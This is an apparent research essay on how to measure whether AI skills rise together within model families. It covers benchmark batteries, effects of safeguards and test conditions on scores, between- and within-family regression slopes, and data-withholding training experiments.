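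Rerouting requests can distort test scores in a less visible way. Anthropic has said that some sensitive requests to Claude Fable 5 may go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, ProPakistani reports. A tester who gave Fable 5 a set of hacking tasks might get answers from both models, and the score would understate the newer model's skill. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a difference between their hacking scores would come from the safeguards.

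To measure skill separately, the developer has to test the model with the safeguards off. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra on two tests that involve turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 100% on one, ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The public version refuses advanced requests of this kind, so customers could see hacking performance fall even though the underlying skill rose.

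This problem predates Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for high cybersecurity capability. Outsiders who test hacking skills through the public service therefore can't assume that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were tested under the same conditions.

### One family name, several training runs

*Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) places GPT-5.2 in "the GPT-5 series". OpenAI also places GPT-5.4 in the series, but the series name doesn't show whether the two share a base model. OpenAI compares GPT-5.4 Thinking mainly with GPT-5.2 Thinking because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking, though GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialised coding model, came out between them.

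A commenter on *GPT-5.4 is a substantial upgrade* suggests that GPT-5.1 might still use the base model of GPT-4o, from 2024, and that GPT-5.4 builds on a different one. This is an outsider's speculation, but how we should interpret the fall in factual recall depends on which models share a base. If GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 do, later training probably made stored facts harder to retrieve. If they don't, the fall is a difference between two networks, and GPT-5.2 may never have learned those facts.

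Comparing releases by name can also hide a change in model size. ARC Prize's entry for GPT-6 covers three models, Astra, Sol and Luna, while its entry for GPT-6.1 covers only Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.4% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 99.95% for GPT-6. The GPT-6 figure is close to Astra's, so the difference is not evidence that the update made anything worse.

### The scores that developers publish

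OpenAI compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 on tests that included these five.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (professional work) | 70.9 | 70.9 | 83.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 55.6 | 56.8 | 57.7 |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 47.3 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| Toolathlon (using software tools) | 46.3 | 51.9 | 54.6 |
| BrowseComp (finding information online) | 65.8 | 77.3 | 82.7 |

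GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.2 on all five tests, but developers decide which results to put in an announcement. If a new model improves on 14 of 20 internal tests and gets worse on six, the company can publish ten results that all show improvement without misreporting any.

Misreporting seems to be a smaller problem than selective reporting. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores for models from 2023 to 2025 with its own measurements and found that most agreed closely. But accurate scores on selected tests can give a misleading picture of change. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may choose flattering results, and it reduces the effect on its index by adding its own tests and independent leaderboards, which include results whether or not they are flattering.

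Companies also choose which models to release, and Epoch can't test a model that a company uses only internally. If a company abandons a version because it improved at programming but got worse at everything else, the public record will contain only the more balanced version that replaced it. Released model families may therefore improve more evenly than the full set of models their developers train.

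### What a joint rise can't show

GPT-5.3-Codex scored the same as GPT-5.2 on professional work but improved on the other four tests. GPT-5.4 then gained 12 points on professional work. *Introducing GPT-5.4* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had put "a particular focus" on spreadsheets, presentations and documents in that release. OpenAI therefore seems to have worked on these skills separately. However, the gains don't simply follow the models' advertised purposes. GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding specialist, gained only about one point on SWE-Bench Pro but 27 points in using a computer, though part of the computer-use gain came from the new setting.

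Developers work on many things at once for most releases. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Better pretraining might raise many skills together, while reinforcement learning on programming, browsing and science tasks might raise each of those skills separately.

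Suppose that work aimed at two skills adds $e_1$ and $e_2$ points to them directly, and that a share $t$ of each direct gain transfers to the other skill. The observed gains are

$$g_1 = e_1 + t\,e_2, \qquad g_2 = e_2 + t\,e_1$$

If both skills gain 10 points, the developer may have done 10 points' worth of work on each with no transfer, or could equally have done 6.67 points' worth on each with a transfer of one half. Any value of $t$ from 0 to 1 fits these gains, and only the developer knows $e_1$ and $e_2$.

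Uneven gains are more informative. If the work never directly harms a skill, so that $e_2$ can't be negative, then $t$ can't exceed $g_2/g_1$. From Opus 4.7 to 4.8, the score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose by 24 points and the score on SimpleQA Verified by one, which would limit transfer from advanced mathematics to factual recall to about 0.04. Allowing for chance, the true gain in recall could have been as much as five points, which would raise the limit to about 0.2. A low limit isn't surprising for this pair, because few people would expect mathematics to teach a model unrelated facts. The chess score rose by 11 points between the same two releases, which would limit transfer from mathematics to chess to 0.46 but is also consistent with no transfer.

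## What a longitudinal study of one model family would have to measure

A study planned in advance could avoid the problems with public release tables. Researchers would give the same tests to successive models in one family, estimate how changes in each skill relate to changes in the others, and then run experiments to find out why.

### A battery that outlasts the models

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) examined three model families and found that the benchmarks developers use can vary from one release to the next even within a family, partly because harder versions replace the ones that models have mastered. A longitudinal study needs the same tests from the first checkpoint to the last, and the testers should choose them before seeing any results.

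The choice of benchmarks can greatly affect how many declines a study finds. *The Moving Target* (2026) tested successive generations of open chat models on the same trust benchmarks, including one on truthfulness. Scores fell in 19 of 40 comparisons between neighbouring generations, compared with one of 25 in the Opus table. The average change, up or down, was 8 points, compared with about 2 points in a reference calculation that assumed only chance differences. Trust benchmarks measure habits as well as abilities, so a lower score doesn't always mean a lost skill, but a study that tested only the skills developers advertise would have missed these declines.

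The questions have to stay unpublished, or the next model may be trained on them. Testing a commercial model usually sends the questions to the developer's servers, so the testers also need the developer to agree not to keep them. The questions should range widely enough in difficulty that the earliest checkpoint gets some right and the latest still gets some wrong. Each test also needs many questions. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 7 points with 50 questions and 1.6 points with 1,000. Three of the tests in *ZGCM-1* have 50 questions each, so one question is worth two points, and the developers treat only the overall trend on those tests as informative.

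Even a good battery will eventually need harder items. Anchor items, which stay in every version, make scores comparable across versions. Suppose one release scores 80% on the old version of a test and the next release scores 60% on the new version. If the later release did better on the anchors, the lower score is probably due to harder items rather than a loss of skill.

If an anchor item leaks into the training data, later checkpoints will score too high on it and the whole scale will drift. Educational testers look for such items by checking whether two groups of equal overall ability do equally well on each one. If they don't, the item shows differential item functioning (DIF). *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) applies this check to model families and rebuilds benchmarks to favour the items with the least DIF. A longitudinal study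 would run the same check on earlier and later checkpoints of one family.

The battery should also include skills that the developer did not target. Only the developer can say which those are, so outsiders have had to guess. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared capability estimates from nine benchmarks that AI companies had optimised for with estimates from ten that they had not, and found no statistically significant difference. But it classified the benchmarks the same way for every company, and one company may train heavily on a skill that another ignores.

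### Every checkpoint, under the same conditions

Released models are a selected sample of checkpoints. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a quick 19-case test that the developers used to find the best checkpoints in two training runs. Scores fluctuated between nearby checkpoints, falling as low as 14, and each shipped model had the highest score in its run. Some of that lead was probably luck, which a study of shipped models alone would count as growth.

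Testing every checkpoint also catches skills that appear and later fade. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracked induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, a measure of the internal mechanism behind induction fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training.

Old releases can be hard to obtain. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) gave four OpenAI models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, the same 615 questions, and chose OpenAI because all four were still reliably accessible. Average scores rose from 63.9% to 80.7%, then 84.9%, then 87.2%. This is the right kind of comparison, but four releases give only three changes. Testers who want more changes to compare should store their results item by item from the start, because a developer may withdraw a model before anyone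 thinks of a new analysis.

Prompts, tools, reasoning settings and safeguards must also stay the same. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured success at different token budgets. On most benchmarks, newer models did better at the largest budget, but whether they also gained more from each extra token depended on the benchmark. A small token budget could therefore hide a new model's progress on one skill but not another, so testers should run each checkpoint at several budgets. To measure dangerous skills, they also need a version of each checkpoint with the safeguards off.

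### Two slopes instead of one

With such data, a researcher can separate differences between families from change within them. Let $g_{ft}$ be the general level of family $f$ at release $t$, and $\bar g_f$ the family's average over its releases. For each skill $y$,

$$y_{ft} = a + B\,\bar g_f + W\,(g_{ft} - \bar g_f) + \text{error}$$

The slope $B$ is the difference in the skill that goes with a one-point difference in average general level between families. The slope $W$ is the change in the skill that goes with a one-point rise in a family's general level above its own average.

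The general level, $g$, has to be calculated from skills other than the one being studied. If $g$ included hacking, a rise in hacking would also raise $g$, and the two would seem related even if no other skill had changed. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took this precaution when predicting scores on a public leaderboard's economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work. Zhu excluded each benchmark from the factors used to predict it but kept the other economic benchmarks, and acknowledges that leaving out the whole group would be a sharper test. A study of hacking could similarly calculate $g$ once with coding tests and once without them. A single general level may also not be enough. With linear methods, Zhu predicted the economic scores better from three factors than from one, though one factor did better with methods based on decision trees.

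Someone who ignores families and fits a single line through all the models gets the slope

$$b = p\,B + (1-p)\,W$$

where $p$ is the share of the variance in $g$ that lies between families. Suppose $p = 0.5$, $B = 0.8$ and $W = 0.2$. The pooled slope is then 0.5. If a developer's next release gains 10 points of general level, the pooled line predicts a 5-point gain in the skill, but the model predicts only 2. Using cross-model data to predict one family's path therefore assumes that $B = W$.

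*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) gives a pooled line of this kind for 34 frontier models, where each extra point on a software benchmark goes with 0.513 more points on GPQA. The line doesn't separate $B$ from $W$, so it doesn't show whether one company's next ten points in software will bring five on GPQA. Test conditions also matter, since a model with the same weights moved 7.8 points relative to the line when only the amount of computing it used to answer changed.

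The two slopes can differ in real data about language models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tested whether models that represent different languages in similar ways also transfer skills better between languages. For one measure of similarity, the relation was weakly positive across all the models but zero or negative within three of the four families. The positive relation came from differences between family averages. Each family had only five models, so the result within each family is very uncertain. The relation is also between an internal measure and a skill, not between two skills.

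To estimate $W$, the researcher subtracts each family's average from its scores and fits a line to what remains. *fixest* (2026), which documents the statistical software of that name, explains how this subtraction relates to fixed-effects estimation. This gives a single $W$ for all families, but forecasting Claude's scores requires Claude's own slope. We can let each family's slope be $W_f = W + w_f$, where the deviations $w_f$ have variance $\tau^2$. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) fits a model of this form to multilingual test results, with a separate starting level and gain from increased size for each family.

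Methods of this kind combine a family's own data with data from the others. If $s_f$ is the standard error of the slope from the family's own releases, the combined estimate is approximately

$$\hat W_f = k\,W_f^{\text{own}} + (1-k)\,W, \qquad k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_f^2}$$

Suppose the slope estimated from a family's own releases is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.3, the average slope is 0.8, and $\tau$ is 0.2. Then $k$ is 0.31 and the combined estimate for the family is 0.62. This estimate still comes mostly from other families, and only more data on the family itself will change that.

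$W$ also depends on what varies within the family. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) arranges open models in a grid of family and size, so that the architecture and the mix of pretraining data stay fixed within each family. A slope from such a grid describes what happens when a developer makes a larger model. It might not apply to the next release, which may be the same size with different post-training.

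### Why changes and not levels

Because any two rising series of scores correlate, it is more informative to ask whether the releases that gained unusually much in one skill also gained unusually much in the other. In terms of the regression, this means fitting

$$\Delta y_t = c + W\,\Delta g_t + \text{error}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change since the previous release. The constant $c$ absorbs any steady rise in the skill that happens whether or not $g$ improves.

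*OmniVChat* (2026) reports both correlations for a model learning to hold spoken conversations about video. Over 51 points in one training run, scores on two test sets correlated at 0.979, while changes from one checkpoint to the next correlated at 0.382. The skills could be less closely related than the levels suggest, but chance error also affects changes more than levels. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of 2.8, while the true difference between neighbouring checkpoints may be less than a point. Averaging consecutive checkpoints into blocks raised the correlation between changes to 0.911. This higher figure is more plausible because the two sets test the same kind of skill.

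But longer intervals bring back part of the original problem. Models often learn quickly at first and slowly later, so gains on any two tests may be large early in a run and small towards the end. To check for this, *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) removes straight and curved time trends from both series before correlating them, and separately correlates changes over intervals of about one pass through the training data.

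### Eight releases or forty checkpoints

A correlation from a few changes is very imprecise. The usual calculation converts the correlation $r$ to a scale on which its errors are roughly normal,

$$z = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

then goes 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converts back. A correlation of 0.6 from eight release-to-release changes has a 95% interval from about −0.18 to 0.92. The skills might be almost perfectly linked or might trade off slightly. With 40 changes, the interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.77.

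In the Opus series from 4.5 to 4.8, the changes in chess and factual recall correlate at 0.95. But there are only three changes in each skill, so the standard error formula divides by zero and gives no confidence interval.

These figures assume that the changes are independent, which they often aren't. A new block of training data may raise scores for several checkpoints in a row. If each skill's changes correlate at 0.6 with its own previous change, and this carry-over fades steadily, 40 changes are worth about 19 independent ones and the interval widens to between 0.20 and 0.83. Testing more often within the same run therefore narrows the interval less than the number of added changes would suggest.

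Open models have enough checkpoints for such a study. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists 42 for OLMo-3 across three stages of training, though they are unevenly spaced and all belong to one model. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* calculates a correlation within each run and treats the runs, not the checkpoints, as the independent cases. If all of 90 runs give a positive correlation, we can be 95% confident that at least 96% of such runs would. For eight families that all show a positive correlation, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 63%. A study of one family, however detailed, provides only one case for answering questions about families in general.

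### Whether the test still measures the same skill

A fixed test may stop measuring what it measured at first. Suppose a mathematics test has one group of problems that requires setting up equations and another that requires long sums. An early release scores 60% on the first group and 40% on the second. A later release can use a calculator and scores 62% and 95%. The average rises from 50% to 78.5%, but the later release is hardly better at setting up equations.

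Psychologists call the property that the test has lost measurement invariance. Write the score on item group $j$ at checkpoint $t$ as

$$y_{jt} = \tau_j + \lambda_j\,\eta_t + \text{error}$$

where $\eta_t$ is the skill, $\tau_j$ reflects how easy the items are, and $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the score depends on the skill. The test is invariant if $\tau_j$, $\lambda_j$ and the amount of error stay the same at every checkpoint, because then any systematic change in scores must come from $\eta_t$. In the example, the calculator raised $\tau_j$ for the long sums. The same condition applies between families, and it is close to one of the conditions under which Borsboom expects a factor structure to carry over from groups to individuals.

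The simplest check is to test both releases with and without the calculator. If the earlier release also scores about 95% on long sums when it has one, the gain came from the tool. A change in training method is harder to undo, since a model that has learned to reason at length may not be able to stop completely. The testers can still compare the gains on different groups of items. If the gains diverge as sharply as in this example, the testers should report two skills instead of one, because an average would hide the difference. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) gave several Gemini versions the same 428 items in nine subtests. In its overall statistical model, the odds of a correct answer are 32 times higher for Gemini 3.0 Flash than for Flash 1.5, but we need the results for each subtest to learn whether the skills rose together.

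### The missing split

No published study seems to have split the correlations among AI benchmarks into between-family and within-family parts, although one may exist. Several studies come close.

*AI Cartography* divides the variance of leaderboard scores by architecture and contributor, and lets the gain from model size vary across both. Architecture accounts for 13% of the variation in that gain and contributor for 17%. This analysis covers only scores and their relation to size, so it doesn't measure how far mathematics and instruction-following rise together within one architecture.

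Other researchers have adjusted for a common influence without separating models by family. Krakauer adjusted for release date. Zhu did the same for 96 model configurations with complete scores, which reduced the first factor's share of the variance by 14.9 percentage points. Zhu also reports that the average correlation on the Hugging Face leaderboard fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns adjusted for a scaling law. In each case, the remaining correlations still mix differences between families with differences within them.

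*From Understanding to Generation* (2025) analyzes change within each model separately from differences between models. It correlates two sets of results over the checkpoints of each of eight models, then compares how the models rank. However, the two sets come from the same tasks in different formats, one of which requires the model to generate an answer, so they provide little evidence about whether different skills rise together.

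*Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility* (2026) did this exact calculation for families of image benchmarks. It studied scores meant to predict how useful synthetic images would be as training data, using 21 variants of seven benchmarks. One score's correlation with usefulness was 0.677 between the benchmark families and 0.235 within them. For the best score, the figures were 0.893 and 0.524. Anyone with a leaderboard table and a reliable list of which models belong together could repeat this for AI skills in an afternoon, but the list is difficult to make.

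### Leaving a skill out

Even a perfect longitudinal record would not show whether skills rise together because of transfer or because the developer trains each one. The copying experiment described earlier can distinguish these causes if the comparison is fair. Copies trained without a block of programming data need the same amount of neutral text in its place, or they would also get less training. The difference in programming skill between copies trained with and without the block then measures the direct effect, and differences in other skills measure transfer.

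The opposite approach is to withhold material. Two sets of training runs use the full recipe, except that in one set ordinary text replaces everything about, say, computer security.

Each version needs several runs with different random seeds. Suppose scores from otherwise identical runs have a standard deviation of 2 points because of chance in the data order and starting weights. With two runs of each version, the 95% margin of error on the difference between versions is 8.6 points. With five, it is 2.9. The two experiments with maths-only training used single runs, and instruction-following rose in one and fell in the other. In *Neurograf v1* (2026), the developers trained five Romanian-first models, from 160 million to 6 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order and saved 130 states for comparison, but they also trained each size only once.

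For a skill that the developer leaves out, the explanations for rising scores make different predictions.

| Explanation | The omitted skill, as the others improve | Other skills, when its data goes back in |
|---|---|---|
| One shared ability | Rises about as much as the cross-model trend predicts | All rise, if the data raises the shared ability |
| Skills help one another | Rises by less than the trend, and mostly when related skills improve | Related skills rise most |
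| Developers train each skill separately | Stays flat | Stay the same |
| Training teaches a better way of answering | Rises early, then stops | Change little once the model answers in the right form |

Suppose hacking rises by 20 points with security data and by 12 without it. This result rules out purely separate training, but it fits both skills that help each other and a shared ability combined with some direct practice. Further runs could replace the programming data with enough mathematics to bring the model to the same general level. A gain in hacking that is still 12 points favours a shared ability, while a gain of 3 means that most of the earlier gain depended on programming.

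Leaving a skill out of the training data completely is difficult. Ordinary web pages and code comments discuss computer security, for example. The researchers should therefore withhold data in steps, first worked examples of attacks, then all security material, then all code, and see at which step the skill stops rising. They should also set their thresholds in advance, as Zhu did. Zhu predicted that adjusting for date would lower the first factor's share by at least 15 points, and counted the prediction as failed when the share fell by 14.9 points.

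The results for one family may not apply to another. *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (2026) compared how models from five families responded to training on mathematics, code, science and reading. The families responded differently, and the differences depended on the subject. These results apply only to those five families, but they are a reason to repeat any withholding experiment in more than one family.

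### Who could run each part

Open-model groups could start with the experiments on small models. Testing six skills with five seeds each, plus five control runs, requires 35 runs. If each run trained a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, all 35 would need about 2.4% of the computation that went into the 7-billion-parameter model in *ZGCM-1*. Continuing training from a checkpoint of that larger model 35 times, for 50 billion tokens each time, would need about 42%.

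Some evidence suggests that experiments on small models are informative about larger ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) changed the training data of small and larger models and found a strong correlation between their losses, which was stronger when the small models were trained with more computation. But the larger language model had 760 million parameters, and no model of that size can carry out a simulated network attack. Small runs can measure transfer from mathematics to programming exercises, but not transfer involving skills that small models don't have.

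Evaluators with early access, such as government institutes, are best placed to hold the unpublished battery. They can test several developers' models in the same way, and the UK AI Security Institute has already tested more than one checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview. To measure 40 changes, they would need access throughout a training run, with safeguards off, rather than for a few days before each release. They would also need a list of the skills the developer targeted, preferably before they see the scores.

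Only the developers can do the withholding experiments on frontier models. Repeating a pretraining run five times would be far too expensive, so they would probably have to branch from an existing checkpoint and withhold data during post-training, when a company knows most precisely which tasks it is adding. This would not show how much of the skill came from pretraining. A company might also prefer not to publish the result, particularly if hacking skill rose without any security data, so it should agree with the evaluator on what to publish before the runs begin.
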